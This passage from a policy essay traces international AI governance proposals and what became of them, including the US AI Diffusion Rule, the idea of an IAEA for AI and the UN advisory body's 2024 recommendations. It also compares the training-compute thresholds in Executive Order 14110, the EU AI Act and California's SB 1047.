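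The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, came closer to auditing. Its AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 to countries inside and outside Europe. Each state that joins must have a mechanism to oversee compliance (Article 26) and must report on its measures to a Conference of the Parties within two years, then periodically after that (Article 24). The Conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it can't inspect or certify a country, and a poor report has no consequences for trade.

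The convention also differs in what it protects, namely human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts activities that protect national security and gives each state some choice over how to address private companies. There is no reason to credit the paper for the conference, since many treaties have one like it and the drafting committee began work in 2022, before the IAIO proposal existed.

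Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, a developer in Texas or Shenzhen has to meet the same requirements as one in Munich to sell in the EU, and usually has to appoint a representative there. These requirements apply to the product and the company, so market access doesn't depend on how well the developer's home country regulates AI. Article 39 allows testing bodies outside the EU to assess certain AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but the EU is then recognising the testing body, not the country's oversight of AI.

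European lawmakers already had a model for certifying countries in EU data protection law, but they included no equivalent in the AI Act. Under data protection law, the European Commission can decide that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, after which data can flow there without further authorisation.

The **G7 reporting framework** requires even less of governments. Companies that develop advanced AI can answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct, and the OECD has published their answers since 2025. Nobody audits the answers, and companies that don't take part keep their access to markets. The underlying principles have wide support. Of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), sixteen are Friends of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative behind the code.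 The share is probably lower elsewhere, because the paper covers jurisdictions chosen partly for their role in international AI governance.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States, acting alone, produced the closest official counterpart to conditional market access. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, as the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) explains. Eighteen allies and partners could buy American AI chips almost without restriction. A group of adversaries, including China, still could buy practically none. Every other country faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027.

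Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, called the tiers an admission that enforcement has practical limits. American officials could not watch every data centre, so they tried to reduce the number of surplus chips that might reach China.

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the exemption was for places that protect technology well and whose technology sectors fit American security and foreign policy interests. The tiers did not follow the quality of a country's AI oversight. The list of exempt countries in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, includes Germany but not Poland, though both are in NATO. Both are also subject to the EU's AI Act, so tiers based on AI regulation should have treated them alike.

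A government in the middle tier could double its cap by aligning its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. This condition resembles the IAIO's requirement that a certified state enforce the regime itself. AGORA's copy lists no country that had given the necessary assurances.

Companies could gain much more than governments. A firm based in the middle tier could apply to become a "National Validated End User", which would let it buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times its country's basic cap. It had to remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, prevent uses such as unlawful surveillance, report its chip holdings every six months, and have an accredited assessor certify its security every year. The physical requirements even banned windows in server areas. Some of these conditions match the data-centre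 licence that Trager and colleagues had sketched, which also required chip accounting and strong cybersecurity. But the United States would have been approving companies, which the IAIO was designed to avoid.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), which promised access to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". The conditions for buyers covered theft, smuggling, human rights abuses and where companies could train the most advanced models. They did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities, or any country to have an AI regulator. The rule therefore repurposed the export half of the idea, with demanding security standards but no standard for the safety of AI systems themselves.

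Evidence that the paper influenced the rule is weak. The Carnegie Endowment traces the rule to 2023 export controls, which forced countries such as the United Arab Emirates to seek a licence for each purchase. The Emirati company G42 got its chips after months of talks, in which it agreed to divest from Chinese firms, remove Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. Officials wanted a standard procedure to replace such deals. The Biden White House also named the October 2022 chip controls as a foundation for the rule, and these came ten months before the IAIO proposal.

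The one personal connection between the 2023 proposal and the rule is Lennart Heim, who co-authored the proposal. He published an analysis of the rule, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the day after the rule's release and discussed it on a Lawfare podcast. These comments on a finished text don't show that he advised the drafters. In the analysis's subtitle, Heim asked whether export controls could create an AI ecosystem led by the United States, which is a different goal from a common minimum standard. The link between the proposal and the rule is graded as resemblance only.

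Chipmakers and cloud companies opposed the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea", and critics warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Officials replied that China could not export AI chips in large numbers. An IAIO would face the same argument, because threatening to withhold chips works only while nobody else can supply them.

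The rule never took full effect. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have burdened companies, harmed innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". A certification scheme would also leave some countries in a lower tier, but it would at least give them a published standard to meet. Under the rule, there was no audit that Poland, for example, could pass to join Germany in the higher tier.

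American policy then moved towards selling more AI technology abroad. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) presented exports as a way to get foreign buyers to adopt American standards along with the product. MeriTalk reported that in January 2026 the president signed a proclamation giving the government a 25% share from foreign sales of certain advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. China was among the permitted buyers, though the administration still spoke of national security conditions.

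### Objections to conditional market access

A country shut out of certified markets could complain to the World Trade Organization. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that the bans could be lawful, assuming trade law covers AI at all, which is debatable. WTO agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, if the restrictions don't discriminate arbitrarily, and have separate exceptions for essential security. The agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours measures that follow international standards, which the IAIO could supply.

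The bans might still have to pass what trade lawyers call a necessity test. A WTO panel would weigh how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The paper expresses confidence about the importance of the goal, but concedes that the ban's contribution and the alternatives depend on its design. This is a large concession, because the EU already uses an obvious alternative, setting requirements for each product wherever it comes from. One reply is that testing the finished product reveals little about how well the developer guards the model against theft or what the developer does with it before anything goes on sale, while oversight by the home country can cover both.

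Import bans also require customs officers to identify the banned goods. They can see which country's airline has landed, but they can't tell from a pump that its designer used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They point to techniques for marking digital files and to chain-of-custody audits, in which every firm documents the origin of its inputs, as sellers of certified timber do. These methods could work for a component that a manufacturer buys and installs, such as driving software, but would hardly work for advice that an engineer got from a chatbot.

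A narrower ban on the models and online services themselves would be easier to apply, though it would put less pressure on uncertified countries. Even this ban would be hard to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted such models from its controls.

The hardest problem was that governments had no standard for auditors to apply to frontier AI. FATF issued its 40 recommendations in 1990, less than a year after its creation, but money laundering was a familiar crime, whereas AI safety testing was barely a field in 2023. Trager and colleagues tried to get around this by settling the structure first, and thought a partial consensus among a few major players would be enough to begin. Governments would then have had to accept trade penalties for failing a test that nobody had yet written. It would have been less demanding for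 them to start with voluntary audits against the G7 code and add penalties once several countries had passed.

Researchers have begun assessing cross-border oversight on their own. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* include international recognition of certification, joint investigations with other countries, rulings against foreign AI providers, and market-access arrangements for foreign AI services.

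## The nuclear agency model before the UN advisory body, 2023 to 2024

Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries partly because they expected rival governments to distrust international inspectors. The leaders of OpenAI wanted such inspectors, and in May 2023 they proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA. In June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured the idea. In October he appointed a group of experts whose terms of reference mentioned a new international agency, but nearly eleven months later the group declined to recommend one.

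### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a state without nuclear weapons must place all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and reports any changes. IAEA staff compare these reports with the records at each site. Inspectors also visit to count containers, weigh material and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

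The accounting comes down to one sum:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should then hold 530 kg. If inspectors measure 528 kg, 2 kg is missing on paper. No plant can measure everything perfectly, so the IAEA considers the instruments' accuracy before it suspects anyone. It also uses a fixed amount to judge how much missing material would matter. For plutonium this is 8 kg, the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb.

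If a state can't or won't explain a problem, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The Board had reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The sum also covers only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been running a secret enrichment programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but each state decides whether to accept it. Far more states have signed a basic agreement, 182 according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence,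 which Guterres appointed.

Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because weapons-grade material is scarce, takes a large plant to make, and gives off radiation. States also got help with nuclear power, agriculture and medicine in return for letting inspectors in.

Even with these advantages, agreement took decades. In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States offered to hand all dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep additional countries from getting the bomb.

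### The proposals of 2023

In *Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for still more capable systems, which they called superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed them, and set required levels of security. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make the plan workable.

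As steps toward the agency, they proposed that companies first adopt some of its likely requirements voluntarily and that individual countries then impose them. The agency would deal with existential risk, and each country would decide what an AI may say. The post also suggested an international limit on how fast AI capability could grow each year.

The proposal would have exempted systems below the threshold from licences and audits. It described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies, which put the products OpenAI was then selling outside the agency's reach. Altman had proposed a broader scope a week earlier, when he asked Congress for an agency to license the development of large models, as Quartz reported. The two requests are compatible, since one concerned American law and the other a future treaty. The international proposal did not specify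 the threshold, say who would appoint the inspectors or offer countries anything in return for admitting them.

Guterres responded to the general idea within weeks, saying at a press conference on 12 June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. Addressing the Security Council on 18 July, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the aviation agency and the climate panel as models alongside the IAEA. This made his proposal much vaguer, because a panel that summarises research has very little in common with an agency that inspects reactors.

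Scholars had already drawn on the IAEA. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman modelled a proposed AI agency on it in 2021, and Ho and colleagues included IAEA-style inspections among their options in July 2023. One of Ho's co-authors was Miles Brundage, whom OpenAI's leaders thanked in their post. Later academic proposals went beyond inspections and borrowed other parts of the nuclear system. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposed that participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly keep essential inputs from states that stayed out. "NPT+", a plan by Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), would let a limited number of states have advanced AI under agreed norms of use and give the others a share of the benefits.

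### What inspectors would count

The obvious counterpart to uranium is the advanced chip. Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose study Hatz discusses, argued that governments can control chips in a way they can't control data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They conceded that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because chips aren't radioactive. Another difficulty is that anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters can run it without repeating the training.

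Nuclear safeguards detect theft by accounting for material, so 8 kg of stolen plutonium would appear as an 8 kg shortfall. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the same accounting would show nothing missing. An agency that counts chips could therefore detect preparations for a large training run, but it would need another method to learn where the finished model went.

The threshold for inspection would also have to change over time. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of the computing needed to train a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. A model that takes $100 million of computing to train would take about $1 million four years later. If an agency didn't keep lowering its threshold, it would soon miss dangerous models, but doing so would give it many more firms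 to inspect.

Mauricio Baker (2023) made the best case for going ahead anyway. Baker studied the successes and failures of nuclear arms control verification and concluded that the difficulties with AI could be reduced to a level governments had managed before, but only if they concentrated on hardware and developed the technical methods in advance. In 2023, most of those methods had yet to be invented.

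### Whom they would inspect, and what they would see

IAEA inspectors visit privately owned nuclear power stations in Japan because the state signed the agreement and has to let them in. This weakens the common objection that the nuclear model doesn't suit AI because private companies build it, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. The location of AI developers is a bigger problem. As Trager and colleagues had pointed out, copying the nuclear treaty's exemption for the leading states would leave out most frontier developers.

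An AI agency would also find it harder to protect secrets. A nuclear inspector can weigh a container without learning how to design a warhead, but Trager and colleagues feared that an inspector of frontier models might learn how the developer built them. Jeffrey Ding (2024) found the same problem on a smaller scale in American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. When the safety technology was more complex, each side had to reveal more to share it, so sharing required more trust.

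One way to better protect company secrets is to inspect only things that reveal little, such as the number of chips in a building. But OpenAI's leaders wanted inspectors to test the models, and an agency with narrower powers would learn less about whether those models were safe.

### What the bargain would be

In the 1950s, a country that wanted a research reactor had few places to go for help, which gave the IAEA something to offer. AI companies, by contrast, sell their services almost everywhere, and some give their models away. An AI agency could still offer the inducements that Ho and colleagues had listed, such as computing power, but only if the suppliers agreed. O'Keefe's plan would also penalize states that don't take part by withholding inputs from them.

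Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledged that such clubs could widen the gap between rich and poor states, as critics say the nuclear system did. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) concluded from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They thought a broad agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agreed on what stability between them would look like. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons. Nothing comparable had happened with AI by 2023, and experts still disagreed about which risks were serious.

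Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that most of its uses don't require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. The theory of deterrence supplies precise terms for rivalry between AI powers, and the failures of nuclear diplomacy serve as warnings. Bold ideas for AI are also easier to raise because statesmen once seriously discussed international ownership of atomic energy. In this view, even finding that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is useful.

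This is a good defence of the analogy as a research tool, but it does little to support an "IAEA for AI". An official drafting a treaty needs to know what the inspectors will measure, so the similarity between AI and nuclear technology does matter there. Hatz accepts that critics have shown it would be inappropriate to copy the IAEA directly.

### A mandate to consider an agency

The UN first suggested an AI advisory body in 2020, and Guterres appointed one on 26 October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. The members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. Voluntary donations paid for the work.

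The terms of reference called for a first report on options by the end of 2023 and a second by 31 August 2024. The second could include detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. But members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect the prerogatives of UN bodies, national governments and industry. An agency with a right to inspect companies would have been hard to fit within these limits, so the advisory body was less likely to recommend a new agency.

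### The interim report of December 2023

The UN advisory body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 21 December 2023. The body took what it called a "form follows function" approach and recommended no particular institution. It listed seven functions in order of how much institutional power they need, from scientific assessment, which needs the least, to norms, compliance and accountability, which need the most.

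The body also broke these down into fifteen smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. It allowed 6 to 12 months for a regular scientific assessment and 24 to 36 months for negotiating norms. It expected enforcement, emergency response, and monitoring and verification to take more than 36 months, so they would not be ready before the end of 2026. The members wrote that they could not rule out a need for binding global rules and enforcement.

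The advisory body's interim report cited the IAEA as an example of how to spread technology and how states can reassure each other about nuclear safety and security, but largely left out the agency's inspections. For compliance, the body looked to milder precedents, such as the reviews in which UN members examine each other's human rights records.

*UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the United Nations press release accompanying the report, invited comments until 31 March 2024. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, convened experts to discuss four of the seven functions, including incident reporting and emergency response but not compliance, the function closest to the agency proposals. A United Nations white paper on AI governance drew lessons from how the nuclear, aviation and maritime agencies audit and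 monitor, but cautioned that AI is far more decentralised than any of these fields.

### Why the final report recommended no agency

In its final report of September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence declined to propose an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, writing in the introduction that "we are not recommending this action currently". Its two main reasons were that its consultations had shown nobody had yet made the case for such an agency, and that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The body added that it had concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

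The consultations had also produced a legal argument that states would need to accept treaty obligations before an institution could enforce them. The IAEA's history only weakly supports this argument, because the agency opened in 1957, eleven years before the treaty that obliged most countries to accept its inspections. In the meantime, it inspected only what particular states had agreed to submit. Governments could have built an AI agency in the same order, starting with states that volunteered and adding treaty obligations later.

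The members' objections to the nuclear comparison largely matched those of the academic critics. They argued that nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and specific materials, many of them controlled by states, whereas AI is a loosely defined term for technology that both companies and states develop. The IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither. They considered CERN a better but still imperfect model for sharing resources.

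A survey for the report helps explain why the case seemed weak. In May 2024 the UN asked 348 AI experts from 68 countries how worried they were about 14 kinds of harm over the next 18 months. Of these experts, 78% were concerned about damage to the information environment, such as disinformation, and 75% about states using AI in armed conflict. Fewer than half were as concerned about AI systems acting autonomously in ways nobody intended, including loss of human control. OpenAI's leaders had designed their agency to address this danger, but they were writing about the next ten years, so the survey provides little evidence about whether they were right.

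Some organisations that responded to the consultations asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The final report represents a majority consensus, and none of the 39 members had to endorse every point, so it is impossible to tell how many would have preferred an agency.

### What would reopen the question

The body wrote that a stronger institution might become necessary if the risks of AI grew more serious and more concentrated. It named three possible triggers:

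- the prospect that somebody will develop AI systems that no one can control or contain
- the deployment of systems that no one can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024

The body gave no test for any of these triggers. It suggested that a scientific panel could commission research on the matter, and left member states to decide whether to begin formal talks. It also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, yet at least two of the triggers describe a threat that has already emerged or is about to. A trigger based on a measured ability, with an official responsible for announcing that a model had reached it, would have given governments more time.

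In their report, the members recommended against founding an agency yet, but they sketched what a later one might do. It could write safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace or could cause grave human rights abuses, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations, coordinate emergency responses, and promote peaceful uses. These functions are close to those of an IAEA for AI.

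### The seven recommendations

The body proposed a set of smaller institutions instead of an agency. An independent scientific panel would report every year, and governments would hold a policy dialogue twice a year. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards for AI. A network of training centres and a global fund would help countries that lack computing power, data or skilled people. A data framework would set common terms for the use of training data. A small AI office within the UN Secretariat would support the other institutions.

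The choice reflects a concern for countries outside existing AI initiatives, which the agency proposals had mostly ignored. The body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Those countries needed a part in the discussion and some access to computing power more immediately than they needed an inspectorate for a handful of American and Chinese firms.

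The labels in the following table apply to the advisory body's recommendations. Governments still had to decide what to do with them, and later created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue from the first two.

| Function in the agency proposals | What the advisory body recommended in 2024 | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set safety standards for powerful AI | An exchange that registers existing standards and looks for gaps | Narrowed | Resemblance only |
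| Inspect and audit developers | Nothing; verification is a possible task for a later agency | Dropped | Nothing to grade |
| Restrict deployment and require security | Nothing, even for a later agency | Dropped | Nothing to grade |
| Track computing power and energy use | Nothing; the interim report had suggested tracking energy use, for environmental reasons | Repurposed in 2023, dropped in 2024 | Resemblance only |
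| Report incidents | Voluntary sharing of serious incidents at the policy dialogue | Narrowed | Resemblance only; the body cited IAEA and World Health Organization practice |
| Offer technology in return for inspection | A fund and training centres, with no inspections attached | Repurposed | Plausible |
| Coordinate emergency responses | Nothing; a possible task for a later agency | Dropped | Documented for the interim report |

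The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues fared slightly better in the body's discussion than in its recommendations. The body praised ICAO and FATF as useful templates for AI. States enforce ICAO's standards by restricting market access, and FATF's reviews damage the reputation of countries that fall short. Trager and colleagues had relied on both organisations a year earlier, so they plausibly influenced the body, but it made no recommendation based on either template.

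### Who sat on the body, and whom it cited

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* had eleven authors, and none of them sat on the UN advisory body. Neither did Trager, Erdélyi, Goldsmith or OpenAI's three authors. AI companies were better represented. James Manyika of Google was one of the two chairs, and the members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. There is no record that Murati argued for her colleagues' proposal.

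Ian Bremmer is the exception among those who had published designs. He was one of the body's two rapporteurs, and in August 2023 he and Mustafa Suleyman had proposed the Geotechnology Stability Board. They called their approach "technoprudential", by analogy with the rules that protect the financial system as a whole. Four months later the United Nations interim report suggested a "techno-prudential model" to protect global stability from AI. The final report reduced this to a favourable account of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, and a mention of emergency response among the tasks of a possible future agency.

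The case that the other scholars influenced the advisory body rests on similarities between their proposals and its own. Ho and colleagues had named Gavi and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, as precedents for an institution that spreads access to AI, and the advisory body cited both in its plan for a fund. But most UN officials would think of those two examples first anyway. The final report's discussion of a possible agency cites no academic proposal, although a footnote in the summary links to the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

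## Compute thresholds written into law, 2023 to 2024

The UN advisory body left computing power out of its September 2024 recommendations. By then, the United States and the EU had each made training compute a trigger for new legal duties, and California's legislature had passed a bill that would have done the same. Few ideas from the 2023 papers reached officials faster than compute thresholds. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a threshold in July 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order with the same number on 30 October.

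### Why scholars wanted to count computation

Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety rules for the most capable models, with some applying during training because a thief can steal a model before its release. But nobody could reliably predict what a planned model would be able to do, so regulators needed something they could measure in advance. They could use the computation a training run will take, which developers of large models already estimate because they have to pay for it.

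The cost of 10²⁶ FLOP also made it a useful threshold. By the paper's estimate, that much compute cost nearly $100 million or more in 2023, so a company that crossed the threshold could probably afford to comply with the rules, and universities and small firms could be sure they were exempt. Anderljung and colleagues suggested the number as a possible trigger for the rules and as a blanket exemption for everything smaller, but made no definite recommendation.

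A compute threshold makes sense only if training compute is related to risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) described this relationship as three successive correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors on the training task, such as predicting the next word. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk. Researchers have measured the first correlation across many models and call the results scaling laws. The other two are looser, because larger models do worse at some tasks, abilities can appear suddenly, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, but argued that it was still the best available way to decide which models to look at first.

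*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Sastry and colleagues argued for controlling chips, also lists governments' ability to count compute as one reason to regulate it. Compute thresholds depend mostly on that ability, whereas chip export controls depend on the power to deny chips to a buyer.

Measuring computation also exposes fewer secrets than testing a model does. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can tell a regulator how much computation a customer used without knowing anything about the model's design or data. This partly addresses the concern about inspectors that led Trager and colleagues to prefer certifying countries.

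### A first filter, to be revised often

Heim and Koessler proposed a two-step process. The developer of a model that crosses the compute threshold would first have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results, judged against capability thresholds, would then determine which protections the developer must add. Developers could take some precautions from the start and drop them if the tests showed that the model didn't need them.

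EU law already uses a filter of this kind for online platforms. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, but the number of users doesn't determine how it must address those risks.

Everyone involved expected the threshold to need changing, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it by a formula based on how new models score on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. They also suggested minimal requirements for releasing open models trained with computation just below the threshold, because somebody could download one and train it further.

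Heim and Koessler were less sure that the threshold should fall. They thought regulators should raise it if models just above it proved harmless. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also bring more small firms over a fixed threshold, which was another reason to raise it, though doing so would mean accepting more risk. A formula based only on algorithmic progress would miss these considerations, so there was a reasonable case for leaving the decision to officials, provided they actually reviewed the number.

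### The three texts

| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California's SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fate by the end of 2024 | In effect since October 2023 | In force since August 2024, with duties for these models due from August 2025 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Threshold for general models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations and a cost of at least $100 million |
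| What it triggers | Reports to the federal government | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Safety plans, a means of shutdown, possible liability |
| Who may change it | The Secretary of Commerce | The European Commission | A state agency, from 2027 |
| Reason given for the number | None in the order | None in the Act | It leaves out models already tested and found not to be highly dangerous |

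The American order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their plans for training large models, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. It did not require companies to run such tests or protect their models. Heim and Koessler thought having to report would push companies to do both, because an empty report would look irresponsible.

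The order's thresholds applied only until the Secretary defined better technical conditions, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary then had to update those conditions regularly.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Heim and Koessler doubted that this made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, which means many more laboratories could exceed a low threshold, and data quality matters more for these tools. Researchers also had much less evidence that biological models improve predictably with scale.

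The order also covered computing clusters, meaning groups of linked machines in one data centre, if they could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, and a run at 40% of full speed would take 29 days. The government would therefore learn of any site capable of training a reportable model in about a month, even if the company had not announced plans to train one.

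Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which place it in the systemic risk category, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. In practice, notice can come before training starts, because developers have to reserve computers in advance and so can know they will cross the threshold.

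The Commission can also put a model in the category by its own decision, based on criteria such as the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the quality and size of the data set, and the number of users. A small model with a very large number of users could therefore come under the rules. The rules require the developer to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

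In Recital 111 of the preamble, the drafters called the figure "an initial threshold" and wrote that it should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware change. They defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler took this definition to mean that the category was supposed to keep up with the most advanced models, so the threshold would have to change too. The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" but sets no schedule for doing so.

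The drafters also counted more computation than Heim and Koessler would have. The EU total includes making synthetic training data and fine-tuning, which is further training to improve or specialise a model. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to keep recounting. They found that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% but added as much as 14% in one large case. An extra 14% would bring a model with a main run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold.

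**California's SB 1047** attached the heaviest consequences to its threshold. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to turn those models off. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill also covered some modified versions of large models if a third party had spent at least $10 million on them.

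Because a model had to meet both the compute test and the cost test, falling computing prices would have narrowed the bill's reach. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million when the bill took effect, they would cost about $50 million two years later, and only models trained with at least about 2 × 10²⁶ operations would qualify. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a compute threshold that would fall over time.

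### What the factor of ten meant

In mid-2024, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations was low enough to cover some existing models, while a threshold of 10²⁶ would have applied mostly to the next generation. Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ by July 2024. One developer had reported a model, Inflection-2, above the European threshold of 10²⁵, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it too.

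In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% efficiency performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take about 35 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $69 million, which Clark raised by half to $104 million to allow for bugs and failed runs. Training at the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost a tenth as much. Many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more of them than its drafters had expected.

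Anyone can estimate roughly where a language model falls from two figures that developers often publish:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024:

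6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model's training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold. It passes the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. Once the Act's duties apply, its developer has to notify the Commission and then either show that the model poses no systemic risk or meet all the requirements for models that do.

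Under the American order, the same developer would not have had to report the model, which would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The developer might still have had to report its data centre, but only if it held about 50,000 linked H100 chips, at the speed Clark assumed. In California, the model would have met neither of SB 1047's tests, because it fell short of 10²⁶ operations and, on Clark's figures, would have cost only around $39 million to train.

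Both American texts would therefore not have covered a model that Europeans presumed to be among the most capable in the world. Either choice was defensible. The higher threshold spared companies whose models the public had already used without disaster, while the lower one let regulators verify those companies' safety claims themselves.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

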